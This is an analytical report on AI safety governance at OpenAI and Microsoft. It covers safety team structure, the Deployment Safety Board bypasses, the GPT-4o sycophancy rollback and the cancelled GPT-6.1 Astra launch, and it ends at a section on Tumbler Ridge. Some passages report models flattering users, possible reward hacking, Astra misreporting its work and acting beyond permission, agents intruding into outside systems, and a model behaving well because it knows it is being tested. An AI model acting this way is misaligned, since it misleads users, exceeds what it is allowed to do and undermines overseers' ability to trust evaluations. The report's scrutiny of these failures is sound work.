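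The Financial Times and OpenAI largely agree on who does the company's preparedness work, but not on whether these people still form a team. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, first repeated the newspaper's report without asking OpenAI for comment, then added the company's denial. A spokesperson said that separate research leaders handled cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement, all reporting to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The newspaper had also described senior staff in existing teams taking over separate subjects. In 2025, after an earlier change of leadership, OpenAI had already described its preparedness work as distributed across several teams.

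Constantin argued that no single team now had the whole picture. This would matter if a model was fairly good at both breaking into computers and improving its own software. Two specialists might each judge it acceptable, while someone assessing both abilities together would worry. OpenAI can answer that Jain sees both assessments, but Jain also runs the rest of safety, so they may not be combined unless someone below Jain has the time and the duty to do it.

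### Embedded or separate

The main argument for *embedding* safety staff, or placing them in the teams that build models or products, is that they can act earlier. In the invented case of the strict sports coach, a separate reviewer might first see the chatbot a week before launch and could ask only for a filter or a delay. A safety specialist on the training team could have suggested tests about food and weight months earlier, when adding them would have taken an afternoon. That specialist would also know which fixes were practical and whom to ask for them. Chen gave a similar reason for the July merger, telling WIRED that safety work should have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches.

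The argument for a separate team starts with that colleague's manager. If the manager's success depends on the launch, they can easily postpone the tests about food, and next year they may prefer to hire another engineer over a safety specialist. A separate team has its own positions to fill, and its leader can object to a launch without first persuading the person in charge of it. The team can also compare products, while a safety specialist working on one chatbot may not notice that three other products have the same fault.

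Microsoft's experience is weak evidence against embedding. Its leaders dispersed much of the team because they wanted to launch faster, so any harm that followed could have come from the haste or the smaller team. A fair test would require knowing how many of the transferred employees still looked for harms full time, and whether their new managers listened to them. The case does show that a separate team can be easy to eliminate, since Microsoft ended this one on a single call. But the closure made the news, which might not have happened if several product managers had each let one safety specialist go.

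Having a separate team did not secure resources at OpenAI either. Fortune (2024) reported in May that the company had failed to give Superalignment the computing power it had promised. Research on large models takes a lot of computing power, so a team without it can have its own leader and staff and still be unable to test its ideas. Leike resigned the same month, as Goldman and Kahn (2024) reported in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*.

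Google's history supports the worry about independence. In 2020 the company dismissed Timnit Gebru, an AI ethics researcher, after a paper critical of large language models, which its own researchers were developing. It later dismissed Margaret Mitchell, another research leader. *Google Overhauls Ethical AI Team* described how, amid the uproar, Google put Marian Croak, a vice president of engineering, in charge of a new centre for responsible AI. Working near the people who build models evidently did not protect these critics. Moving responsible AI teams into Google DeepMind could still give them more influence over training, but no public evidence shows whether it has.

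OpenAI's July merger is a more direct test of embedding, and it could either strengthen or weaken the influence of safety staff. Glaese already led alignment, so the change may have given a safety specialist more power over research. But if the safety staff want a delay and the researchers don't, Glaese can now settle the disagreement quickly, without it reaching anyone more senior who could correct a mistake.

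A company can embed most of its safety staff in other teams and give a few people outside those teams the authority to stop a launch, for example through a joint review board like the one Microsoft and OpenAI set up. The cases above weakly favour this mixture. Embedded staff are better placed to prevent problems, but Microsoft's and OpenAI's separate teams mostly lacked power and resources, and embedding their members would not by itself have provided either.

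### What an organisation chart leaves out

One of OpenAI's largest losses of safety staff would not have shown up on an organization chart. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left the company in April 2024, told Fortune (2024) that about 30 people had been working on AGI safety and only about 16 remained by August. He did not think the departures were coordinated, and described people "sort of individually giving up". The closure of the Superalignment team was public, but a team can also lose half its members to resignations while keeping its name and its place on the chart.

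A team's name can also mislead. "Mission alignment" sounds like research on making models behave as intended, and Ropek's article initially described the team as working on safe and trustworthy AI. The version of the article quoted on the website Ftrain instead describes the team's job as explaining OpenAI's mission to the public and employees. If the second description is right, closing the team was a much smaller loss to safety research.

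Organization charts also don't show how much time people get to do their work or who settles their disputes. According to Meyer, OpenAI's staff had nine days to test the safety of the model GPT-4o before its launch in 2024. Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, often had to settle disputes between cautious researchers and the commercial team. Murati left that September, and any successor would have needed time to earn the trust of both sides.

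Andrea Vallone's work at OpenAI linked safety research to difficult user cases. She founded the model policy team and led its work on how ChatGPT should respond to users in distress or emotionally dependent on it. When she left at the end of 2025, the team was to report to Heidecke until OpenAI found a replacement, according to WIRED's *A Research Leader Behind ChatGPT’s Mental Health Work Is Leaving OpenAI*. Heidecke left the following summer. The Decoder reported that Vallone joined Anthropic to work under Leike, who had also worked on safety at OpenAI.

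Even a well-reported departure can be hard to interpret. By August 2026 OpenAI had also lost its head of ethics, Chloé Bakalar, its only dedicated ethicist, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI’s head of ethics just quit*. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) quoted a source who saw the wider executive departures as an overdue removal of underperforming leaders. It also cited WIRED's report of a messy reorganisation of the teams that oversee alignment for OpenAI's most powerful models. Some of the people who left may have been poor managers, and others may have objected to decisions that the company has never made public.

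## The Deployment Safety Board: a review that could be passed by

OpenAI and Microsoft set up the joint Deployment Safety Board in 2021 to review powerful new models before release. According to testimony in a 2026 trial, Microsoft used a version of GPT-4 in India before the board had reviewed it. OpenAI's former chief technology officer also testified that the chief executive had given her a false reason for letting another model skip the review.

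In the trial, *Musk v. Altman*, Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and later founded a competitor, xAI, accused OpenAI, its chief executive Sam Altman, and Microsoft of betraying OpenAI's charitable mission. The witnesses testified under oath, but they were describing events from several years earlier and answering questions that lawyers had chosen to help their own side.

The safety board was separate from the nonprofit's board of directors, which oversaw all of OpenAI and could dismiss Altman. The directors relied largely on Altman and other executives to tell them what the safety board had decided.

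### What the safety board did

Microsoft (2023) described the process in its reply to questions from the British government before that year's AI Safety Summit. The two companies had agreed on capability thresholds, and a model that crossed one needed a review before its first release or its use in another product. Staff wrote up how they had looked for, measured and tried to reduce risks, and the write-up could include results from deliberate attacks on the model and from tests by outsiders. Microsoft then did its own second review of the finished product, where it could add filters and check whether they worked.

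Such thresholds pick out unusually capable models. The invented sports coach might never have reached the safety board, because a chatbot can give a teenager a starvation diet without any new capability.

Microsoft's description of the board gives no names, numbers or voting rules. The word "joint" suggests that both companies had members on the board, but it doesn't indicate how they settled disagreements.

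It is also unclear whether the board could block a release or only advise against it. There is indirect evidence that it could block one. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of reporting by Keach Hagey of the Wall Street Journal, describes the board as approving individual features. In the winter of 2022, Altman told OpenAI's directors that the safety board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4, but Helen Toner, a director, later learned that it had approved only one. The word "approved" usually implies more than advice. However, Microsoft did not explain what would happen if a review went badly, and it had a council of senior leaders for difficult questions about AI, so executives may have had the final decision. The most likely reading is that both companies were supposed to wait for the board's approval, but that nothing prevented Microsoft from using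 a model it already had.

Toner's testimony also raises doubts about the quality of the reviews. She compared building AI models to alchemy, since there is no clear way to test whether one is safe. In their live coverage of the trial, Robertson, Lopatto and Field (2026) reported that she said the safety board's methods became "somewhat less slapdash" over time. In its early days, the board may not have thoroughly examined even the models it did review.

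### The release in India

Rosie Campbell joined OpenAI in 2021 and left in 2024, after the company closed her team, AGI Readiness. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* (2026) reported her testimony that Microsoft had deployed a version of GPT-4 in India through Bing before the Deployment Safety Board had evaluated it.

The directors heard about the release informally. Windows Central's *Sam Altman oust as OpenAI CEO Microsoft at the center*, which also draws on the Wall Street Journal, reports that an employee told one of the independent directors after a directors' meeting. Altman had attended the meeting, but the directors had not learned of the release from him. Microsoft staff and at least one OpenAI employee therefore knew about it before the directors responsible for overseeing OpenAI did. The formal reporting line had not informed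 the directors, so their finding out depended on an employee deciding to mention it to one of them.

Accounts differ on what Altman did. In *OpenAI #12*, a commentary on Hagey's reporting, thezvi writes that Altman allowed Microsoft to run the test without the safety board's approval. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* describes only a failure to tell the directors. Altman shares responsibility for the bypass itself if the first account is right, and for the silence afterwards if only the second is right. Both pieces summarise the same reporter's work, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation. Campbell's testimony is a separate source for the claim that the release came before the review.

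It is hard to establish when GPT-4 entered the Indian test. Futurism's *Beta Busted* reports that people in India were complaining about a Bing chatbot on Microsoft's question forum by late November 2022, more than two months before its Western launch. Semafor's *Early testers reported problems with Microsofts rogue chatbot Sydney* includes a statement from Microsoft that it had begun testing a chat feature "based on earlier models" in India in late 2020. This statement and Campbell's testimony can both be true if Microsoft began with older models and later switched to GPT-4, but the forum complaints may then have been about an older model.

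That history suggests a fairly innocent explanation for the bypass. The Indian test began before the safety board existed and had been running for two years when staff put a better model into it. They may have thought of the change as an upgrade, and perhaps nobody asked whether it counted as a release. This is a guess, but a review process has to cover such cases because companies often replace the model inside an existing product.

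Microsoft wrote in 2023 that it had used the joint review for several models, including GPT-4. This does not contradict Campbell either, because the review could have come after a release in India.

The clearest consequence was that the directors trusted Altman less. TechCrunch counts the Indian release among the warning signs that led them to dismiss him in November 2023.

### The dispute over GPT-4 Turbo

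The second episode concerned GPT-4 Turbo, a later version of the model. Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, testified that Altman had told her that OpenAI's legal department had decided the model did not need to go through the safety board. When a lawyer asked whether, as she understood it, Altman was telling the truth, she answered "No."

Peters (2026), in *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words*, reported that Murati had checked with Jason Kwon, who joined OpenAI as its general counsel in 2021. She found that his account and Altman's "were not the same thing", so to be safe she made sure the model went through the Deployment Safety Board.

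If this is accurate, the review happened only because Murati doubted what Altman had told her and was senior enough to ask Kwon directly. A product manager who got the same message from the chief executive would probably have accepted it.

The directors heard about the dispute from Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist. At the independent directors' request, he wrote a 52-page memo about Altman's conduct, with a section headed "Lying to Mira About Jason's Opinion About the DSB". According to the October 2025 *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, he sent it to the three of them as a disappearing email because he worried that it would leak. He did not send it to Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions disappear. The concern about a safety review thus reached the directors secretly, as part of a case for dismissing the chief executive. The directors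 dismissed Altman in November 2023 but reinstated him within a week.

The memo adds less to Murati's account than its length suggests. Sarah Eddy, a lawyer for OpenAI, asked Sutskever what he himself knew about the episode. He replied that all the screenshots in that section had come from Murati, that he had not spoken to Kwon, and that he didn't know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the safety board. Looking back, he realised he had not known whether Altman supported or opposed a review either. He said he had since learned no facts that changed his view, but had learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge". The memo and the testimony therefore both depend on Murati, along with whatever the screenshots show.

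Eddy also asked whether Sutskever was sure that Kwon was general counsel at the time, and he could not remember. Her question hints at a possible defence. Another lawyer might have told Altman that no review was necessary, or Altman might have misunderstood a casual remark. Murati's testimony is good evidence that Altman and Kwon gave her different accounts, but weaker evidence that Altman lied, since he would have had to know his account was false.

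It is also odd that a lawyer's opinion mattered so much. Microsoft had stressed that the two companies created the safety board before any law required one, and the board's thresholds were based on what a model could do. A lawyer could interpret the agreement between the companies, but someone with technical knowledge would have to judge whether GPT-4 Turbo had crossed a threshold. If nobody clearly had the authority to decide which models needed a review, an executive in a hurry could ask several people and use the most convenient answer.

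Musk's lawyers presented a harsher version of the story in court. According to Piedmont Exedra, Musk's lawyer Steven Molo claimed, while questioning an expert witness, that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review. The witness, David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School who charged Musk's side $1,500 an hour, replied that directors could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. But Schizer was giving an opinion on facts that Molo still had to prove, and Murati had testified that she got the model reviewed. Her version reflects well on her, but she was in a much better position to know than Molo or Schizer. It also makes Altman's conduct look less serious than Musk's side wanted, which is another reason to believe it.

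Murati described her criticism of Altman as "completely management related". Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* quotes her as saying that her concern was about Altman "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person". It would be wrong to describe her as a safety whistleblower. Still, a review process depends on people believing each other about who has approved what. If they can't, they have to check every approval themselves, and few will have both the time and the standing to do it.

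### What the directors said, and the replies

Toner and Tasha McCauley, another director at the time, described a wider problem with how the directors were kept informed. Both learned of ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 from screenshots on Twitter. According to GeekWire, which read more than 200 court documents, McCauley found it "extremely concerning" that a major release could happen without the directors knowing. Toner was used to hearing little and was not surprised, but she thought it showed that OpenAI had inadequate procedures for decisions affecting its mission.

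In one of the filings, Altman replied that ChatGPT was a "research preview" of existing technology and that the directors had been discussing a chat product for months. He accepted that he had probably not emailed them about the release itself. He has a fair point that the technology was not new, but directors who learn about a launch from Twitter can't ask beforehand whether anyone has reviewed it.

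McCauley testified that the directors had real doubts about whether they could trust what Altman was telling them. She also thought governments should regulate advanced AI more strongly if one chief executive makes all these decisions while the public good is at stake. Toner attributed Altman's dismissal to a pattern of behaviour involving his honesty and his resistance to oversight, with "no one single cause". Neither the Indian release nor the dispute over GPT-4 Turbo therefore explains the dismissal alone.

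Altman testified on 12 May 2026. He disagreed with the witnesses who had portrayed him as dishonest, Ortutay and O'Brien (2026) reported in *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*. That general denial does not explain why he and Kwon gave Murati different accounts. According to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial*, Musk's lawyers used the testimony of Murati, Sutskever and Toner to attack Altman's credibility. They therefore had little reason to explore innocent explanations.

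OpenAI's side gave several answers, but most were about other questions. Its lawyers got Campbell to agree that, in her "speculative opinion", OpenAI's approach to safety was better than xAI's. That may count against Musk, but it has no bearing on whether Microsoft waited for the safety board. In 2024, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, who joined OpenAI's board of directors after Toner and McCauley had left, cited a review by the law firm WilmerHale. Channel Futures' *Ex-OpenAI Board Members* quotes them as writing that the review had rejected the idea that "any kind of AI safety concern" made it necessary to replace Altman. Toner and Murati could accept most of that, since their complaint was mainly that they could not rely on what he told them.

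Robertson and colleagues noted that Microsoft's lawyers repeatedly asked witnesses to confirm that Microsoft, and sometimes its chief executive, Satya Nadella, had not been present at the events they described. Microsoft's absence is a good defense on GPT-4 Turbo, where the dispute was among OpenAI's own executives, but it is no defense on India, where Microsoft ran the test.

The verdict could not settle what Kwon told Altman or whether Microsoft had waited for a review, whichever side won. The jury heard a case about whether OpenAI had betrayed a charitable mission, and the safety board was only part of the evidence.

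### Does a harmless bypass matter?

Campbell accepted that the model Microsoft used in India was not a huge risk. She objected because she thought OpenAI needed to "set strong precedents as the technology gets more powerful", so that people could count on others to follow the safety process by the time a mistake could do serious harm.

Suppose one release in fifty has a serious fault that only the review would catch. Skipping a single review then carries a 2% risk. If skipping becomes normal, the chance that at least one serious fault gets out in fifty unreviewed releases is about 64%. Each decision to skip looks reasonable by itself because the person making it sees only the 2% risk.

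The calculation assumes that one bypass leads to others, and the evidence for that is mixed. Altman allegedly later told Murati that another model could skip the board, which fits Campbell's worry. But nothing in the testimony links that conversation to India, and the model did get its review. Toner also thought the board's methods improved with time. If one bypass had badly weakened the process, the methods would more likely have got worse.

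Campbell's argument also has a drawback, because a board that must examine every small test will be slow, and impatient staff may look harder for ways around it. A limited test can also be a precaution, since it can reveal problems before a larger launch. Microsoft listed gradual release among its safeguards for Bing Chat. A sensible process would therefore let some tests go ahead without a full review, but only with a written exemption from someone outside the team that wants to launch. According to the available accounts, Microsoft went ahead in India without one.

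Two reasons to care about the Indian release are better than precedent. First, Campbell called the model low-risk years later, when everyone knew how GPT-4 had turned out. Before the review, only the people who wanted to use the model had judged it safe enough, and the safety board existed to provide a second judgment. Second, thezvi argues that the release was not trivial, even in hindsight. The chatbot, known as Sydney, later became notorious for disturbing conversations, and thezvi argues that text about the experiment entered the training data of later models and may have affected them permanently. This is speculative, and the effect of the Indian test is hard to separate from that of the much more public launch in 2023.

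A bypass also deprives reviewers of information. Testers in India were reporting problems in public two months before the Western launch. If the safety board had known about the test, it could have asked for those reports and checked whether they applied to GPT-4 too.

OpenAI announced clearer rules in December 2023, a month after the directors dismissed and reinstated Altman. Under the plan quoted by ETV Bharat, a new Safety Advisory Group would review safety reports and send them to the company's leaders and directors at the same time. The leaders would decide, and the directors could reverse their decisions. The plan deals with part of what went wrong over India, because the directors would no longer have to wait for Altman to mention a problem. It would not have helped with GPT-4 Turbo, because nobody submitted that model for review and there would have been no report to send.

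By September 2026, some of the directors also sat on a Safety and Security Committee that oversees how OpenAI manages risk. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined it that month, did not think the AI industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he wrote that the world should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". A public list of releases, with the date each model passed its review, would let outsiders spot another case like India.

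## The GPT-4o update of April 2025: testers' doubts against good metrics

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, after running its usual checks. Some expert testers felt that something was wrong with the new version, but the measurements looked good and the company released it. Three days after completing the release, OpenAI began withdrawing the update because the chatbot had become excessively flattering. Unlike Microsoft in India, OpenAI had not skipped a review. The people making the decision knew about the testers' doubts but gave more weight to the measurements.

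Researchers call this behaviour *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to please its user at the expense of truth or the user's interests. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) included "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions" in its description of the problem. A chatbot that agrees with a frightened man that his neighbours are spying on him could do much more damage than one that praises a silly business plan.

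That account, from 2 May, was OpenAI's second. In the first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and did not mention the testers. The software developer Simon Willison found the first "relatively thin" and compared the second to a good report on a service outage (Willison, 2025). The second account is fairly credible because OpenAI admits in it to a bad decision that outsiders would have struggled to discover. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, adds details that OpenAI left out.

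### How approval became a reward

OpenAI starts an update with a model already trained on a huge amount of text. It first trains this model on examples of ideal answers, then uses reinforcement learning, in which several *reward signals* score the model's answers. One signal may measure whether an answer is correct, another whether it is safe, and another whether users like it. The relative weights of the signals matter as much as which signals are used.

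The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. This signal is useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but people also tend to press thumbs-up when a chatbot agrees with them. OpenAI believed that the update's changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

An invented example shows how this could happen without anyone choosing flattery. A user asks about a plan to open a café that sells soggy cereal. The primary signal scores an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.5, while the feedback signal scores them 0.4 and 0.9. If the primary signal has 70% of the weight, the honest answer wins by 0.68 to 0.62. A change that takes three percentage points from the primary signal would still leave the honest answer ahead, by about 0.67 to 0.63. But three such changes together would reduce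 the primary signal's weight to 61%, and the flattering answer would win by 0.656 to 0.644. Training repeats the comparison over many prompts, so even a narrow win can teach the model to flatter regularly.

OpenAI tested many of its adjustments separately before combining them, and each had looked beneficial. The changes were more varied than in the example, and included better use of memory (what ChatGPT retains about a user) and fresher data. The company saw memory worsen sycophancy in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so broadly. It called its explanation an early assessment, so the thumbs-up signal is the most likely main cause, but this has not been proven.

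### From the test versions to the rollback

Engineers made many candidate versions of the update, each in a slightly different way, and kept the handful that scored best on tests of intelligence and safety. These tests were *offline evaluations*, in which a model answers a fixed set of prompts before any customer uses it.

OpenAI then gave the finalists to small groups of users in an A/B test, which compares how people respond to different versions of a product. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred the answers of one candidate, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily. Nick Turley, who ran ChatGPT and oversaw the update, had made return rates an important measure of success.

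HH also went through what OpenAI calls a "vibe check", in which experienced staff talk to a model at length and judge how it behaves. The Model Behavior team, which was responsible for ChatGPT's tone, thought HH did too much to keep conversations going and gave users too much praise.

| Evidence before launch | What it covered | What it suggested |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Maths, coding, chat, personality, usefulness | Launch |
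| Safety evaluations | Mostly direct harm by malicious users, plus topics such as suicide and health | Launch |
| A/B test | Users' ratings, preferences and habits | Launch |
| Hands-on checks | How the model felt in conversation | Some doubt |
| Launch test for sycophancy | Did not exist | Nothing |

The A/B test had much the same weakness as the training, so the first three rows are less independent as evidence for HH than they look. OpenAI had trained the model partly to get thumbs-up and then judged it partly by counting them, and a flattering model would be expected to do well on both. The safety evaluations mostly covered attempts by users to misuse the model, but a sycophantic model can harm someone who has asked for nothing forbidden.

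OpenAI considered holding the update back because of the testers' doubts, but launched it because the users who had tried it liked it. OpenAI did not name the person who approved the launch in either of its accounts.

The rollout began on Thursday, 24 April, and finished on Friday. Altman announced that the update "improved both intelligence and personality". Complaints began right away. VentureBeat's *Ex-OpenAI CEO and power users sound alarm over AI sycophancy* listed Emmett Shear, who had run OpenAI for 72 hours during Altman's brief dismissal, among the critics. Late on Sunday night, staff changed the system prompt to reduce the model's flattery. On Monday, 28 April, they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

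Also on Monday, the teams that work on ChatGPT met at the San Francisco headquarters to find the cause. They concluded that training had given too much weight to exchanges users liked. Three employees said the Model Behavior team had discussed the flattery on Slack before the launch.

The Slack channel is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's statement that hands-on testing had not "explicitly flagged" sycophancy, and that some testers were more worried about a change in tone and style. Both could be true if people discussed sycophancy in the channel but wrote only "tone" in the formal test results. Or the company's account may understate how specific the warning was. The newspaper's version comes from several employees, but they spoke months later, when everyone knew that the testers had been right.

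### Why unease is hard to pass on

A tester who thinks that a model "feels off" has noticed something real about a conversation but may not know what it is. She can't give a launch meeting a figure for HH's excessive flattery, so her impression is hard to weigh against data showing that more users returned the next day.

She also needs somebody responsible for dealing with the problem. OpenAI had researchers working on emotional reliance and on mirroring, where a model reflects a user's feelings back, but their work was not yet part of launch reviews. People can compare impressions in a Slack channel, but no one person is obliged to respond to them. The company's later promise to "explicitly approve model behavior for each launch" suggests that nobody had been required to give that approval before.

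Even if everyone had agreed that HH flattered users somewhat, they would still have had to decide how much was too much. The Model Spec, OpenAI's written description of how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy, but no launch test set a limit on it. Without a limit, the testers had to argue for a delay, whereas if HH had failed a test that could block the launch, the people who wanted to release it would have had to argue for an exception.

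Trust and safety staff could offer little support. OpenAI's investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, and the company was not yet searching conversations for signs of psychological distress. In March, Altman and other leaders had received strange emails from people who believed that ChatGPT understood them in a way no person ever had. Altman forwarded the emails to a few senior colleagues and asked them to investigate. A tester who had read those emails might have described HH's eagerness as a danger to certain users, a stronger objection than a complaint about tone.

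Data did not always help safety researchers get changes made either. OpenAI's safety researchers had worked with MIT on a survey of more than 4,000 users and a month-long study of 981 people. Those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. The researchers proposed prompting people in very long sessions to take a break. In the fuller text of their investigation, *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the researchers weren't sure how hard to push the product team, and that some colleagues thought the study too small and badly designed. OpenAI shelved the idea for months. The critics had a point, since lonely people may simply use chatbots more. But a break reminder takes little work to add, and could reasonably have needed less proof than a feature that takes more.

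OpenAI had acted on an earlier warning. In 2020 Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher, tested the company's technology with questions about eating disorders and suicide because vulnerable people were using Replika, a companion app built on it. Some of the answers contained disturbing, detailed guidance. After a debate in memos and on Slack, OpenAI and Replika stopped working together, and in 2021 OpenAI banned "adult content" in products built on its models. Krueger later said that some of the harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". Her concern was probably easier to act on because it was about a customer's product, whereas the testers in 2025 were objecting to OpenAI's own.

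### The case for trusting the numbers

A company cannot stop every launch that makes somebody uneasy. A few specialists may dislike a change as a matter of taste, even though ordinary users would welcome it. The Model Behavior team had spent years shaping ChatGPT's voice, so any new voice might have seemed wrong to them. Delaying the update would also have kept its improvements from users. And OpenAI could undo a launch within days, which makes a mistake less serious than shipping a faulty car.

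How much the testers' doubts should have counted depends on how often they had been wrong before. Suppose that one update in twenty has a serious fault, and that testers object to nine in ten of the faulty updates. If they also object to half of the sound updates, an objection raises the chance of a serious fault only from 5% to about 9%. If they object to one sound update in ten, it raises the chance to 32%, which is a good reason to wait. To know which case applies, a company would have to record its testers' doubts at each launch and later check them against what happened.

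The main argument against the launch is that OpenAI could have checked the doubts with little effort. Staff could have given HH and the existing version a few hundred bad plans, false beliefs and angry messages, then had people compare the answers without knowing which model wrote them. The method was not new, since Anthropic had developed an evaluation for sycophancy in 2022. A week's delay would have been minor compared with a public withdrawal. The A/B test was also a poor way to check this doubt, because people may enjoy an answer today that harms them over several weeks. OpenAI conceded in its first account that it had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

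The good metrics were a reason not to abandon HH because of the testers' doubts, but they didn't justify releasing it that week. Unease among a few specialists is enough to justify a short, targeted test, even if it may not be enough to cancel an update.

### What OpenAI changed

In the second account, OpenAI promised to treat hallucination (made-up facts), deception, unreliability and personality problems as possible reasons to block a launch. It had already been testing for hallucination and deception, but had used the results more to track progress than to block releases. It also committed to blocking launches based on "proxy measurements or qualitative signals", even when A/B tests looked good. It promised to add sycophancy tests to launch reviews, give spot checks more weight, sometimes let volunteers try a model early, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations.

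The rollback did not get rid of the problem. It restored GG, a version from late March, and Altman had said that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, which included GG. OpenAI kept GG because going back further would have lost gains in maths, science and coding. It also adjusted the system prompt, a weaker remedy than retraining. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of these people went to hospital and three died. HH, the withdrawn version, was in general use for only a few days, so it can't explain most of these cases. The versions OpenAI left in place for longer are a more plausible contributor, though news reports alone cannot show how many of the crises ChatGPT caused.

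By August 2025 OpenAI was measuring the problem that testers had described only vaguely. For GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default model, it scored answers for sycophancy and used the score as a reward signal in training. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports a sycophancy score of 0.145 for GPT-4o on a fixed set of prompts and 0.052 for GPT-5's main chat model, where lower is better. In early tests with real users, sycophantic answers fell by 69% for free accounts and 75% for paid ones. These are large improvements, but a model trained on a score can learn to improve the score without becoming less sycophantic, which is called reward hacking, so people still need to read the answers.

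The same document shows that a worse result did not automatically stop a launch. GPT-5's main chat model did significantly worse than GPT-4o on tests of threatening hate speech and sexually exploitative content. OpenAI's researchers read the sexual content failures and judged them to be of low severity, and the company released the model while promising improvements. Letting human judgement outweigh bad test results may well have been sensible, but it should then also be able to outweigh good ones.

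In October OpenAI reported results from new test sets for emotional reliance and mental health. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations*, staff also write detailed guides to good and bad behaviour in such conversations, which they use to train models and to track the models' performance before and after release. With such a guide, a tester can cite the specific passage that a model's response violates.

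Commercial pressure continued that same month, when Turley declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users. A linked memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. HH had done very well on a similar measure, but no reporting ties the memo to a particular unsafe release.

OpenAI had intended to retire GPT-4o when GPT-5 came out in August 2025, but kept it available until 13 February 2026. Silberling (2026) reported in TechCrunch's *OpenAI removes access to sycophancy-prone GPT-4o model* that it was still the company's highest-scoring model for sycophancy when it was withdrawn. The May 2025 promise applied to new launches, so a model already in use could remain available with a score that might have blocked a new one.

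### The cancelled launch of September 2026

In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, the clearest sign that it had kept its promise. The model was better than its predecessors at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help. But researchers had raised concerns during internal testing, according to *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) in the Wall Street Journal. The model was not always honest about what it had done. It also kept working without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe.

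As with HH, OpenAI had a model that was more useful in some ways and behaved worse in others. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, described a trade-off between "staying within scope" and "avoiding laziness". A model that never asks permission may delete somebody's files, but asking at every step makes it tiresome to use. In *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety*, Pearl (2026) credited the company for not shipping what he regarded as simply a faulty product. Before May 2025, OpenAI mostly just tracked problems such as deception, so it is a real change for deception to contribute to stopping a launch.

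It was an easier decision than the one about HH, however. The model had done worse than its predecessor in two evaluations, according to *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026), so the researchers had the numbers that the testers had lacked in 2025. OpenAI was also under much more scrutiny. *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries* (Kobie, 2026) listed several recent cases in which OpenAI's agents had broken into outside systems or leaked users' images.

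Those incidents may have done more than the GPT-4o episode to tighten the checks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes stricter alignment thresholds, meaning limits on how badly a model may behave in tests, as a response to its agents' intrusion into the AI company Hugging Face that summer. According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI introduced alignment tests for that model, released on 3 September, that could block wider use even among its own staff, followed by a period of restricted use. In 2025 the company had described its blocking tests as a step before public release, so the newer tests can stop a model earlier, when fewer people are waiting for it.

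The harder part of OpenAI's promise was to stop a model with good scores because experienced testers distrust it. There is no public case of OpenAI doing this. It could have happened without outsiders knowing, since a two-week delay after a bad vibe check would probably not be reported.

Good scores may also have become less reliable. GPT-6 Astra is remarkably aware of being tested, and the newsletter Transformer raised the concern that it might behave well to pass. *GPT-6 Astra*, a commentary on the system card, objects to basing broad claims about a model's alignment on counts of flags in routine tasks. Six days after the launch, OpenAI revised the card to stress that not observing failures does not show that a model is reliable in every setting. These are reasons to take testers' impressions more seriously than in 2025, although a model that recognises an automated test might recognise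 a human tester too.

That September OpenAI also began reporting behaviour incidents under a new public framework, starting with six cases, according to The Irish Times' *‘You do not answer to corporations or governments’* (2026). The framework covers what models have done, so it would probably never include a disagreement in which managers overruled a tester before a launch and nothing visibly went wrong.

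## Tumbler Ridge: investigators, lawyers and the decision not to call the police

In June 2025 OpenAI's automated systems flagged a ChatGPT user who had been describing gun violence. Some staff who discussed the case wanted to call the Canadian police. OpenAI banned the account but did not contact the police. In February 2026 the user, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar, killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in northern British Columbia.

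These employees wanted OpenAI to make a *referral*, a report of a user to the police. That meant acting on a suspicion about someone they knew only from her messages, whereas the testers who distrusted the GPT-4o update two months before the flag had doubts about a product. OpenAI has confirmed the flag, the ban and the lack of a referral. The plaintiffs and the company still dispute who decided against a referral and why, and no court has ruled on it.

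### From the flag to the attack

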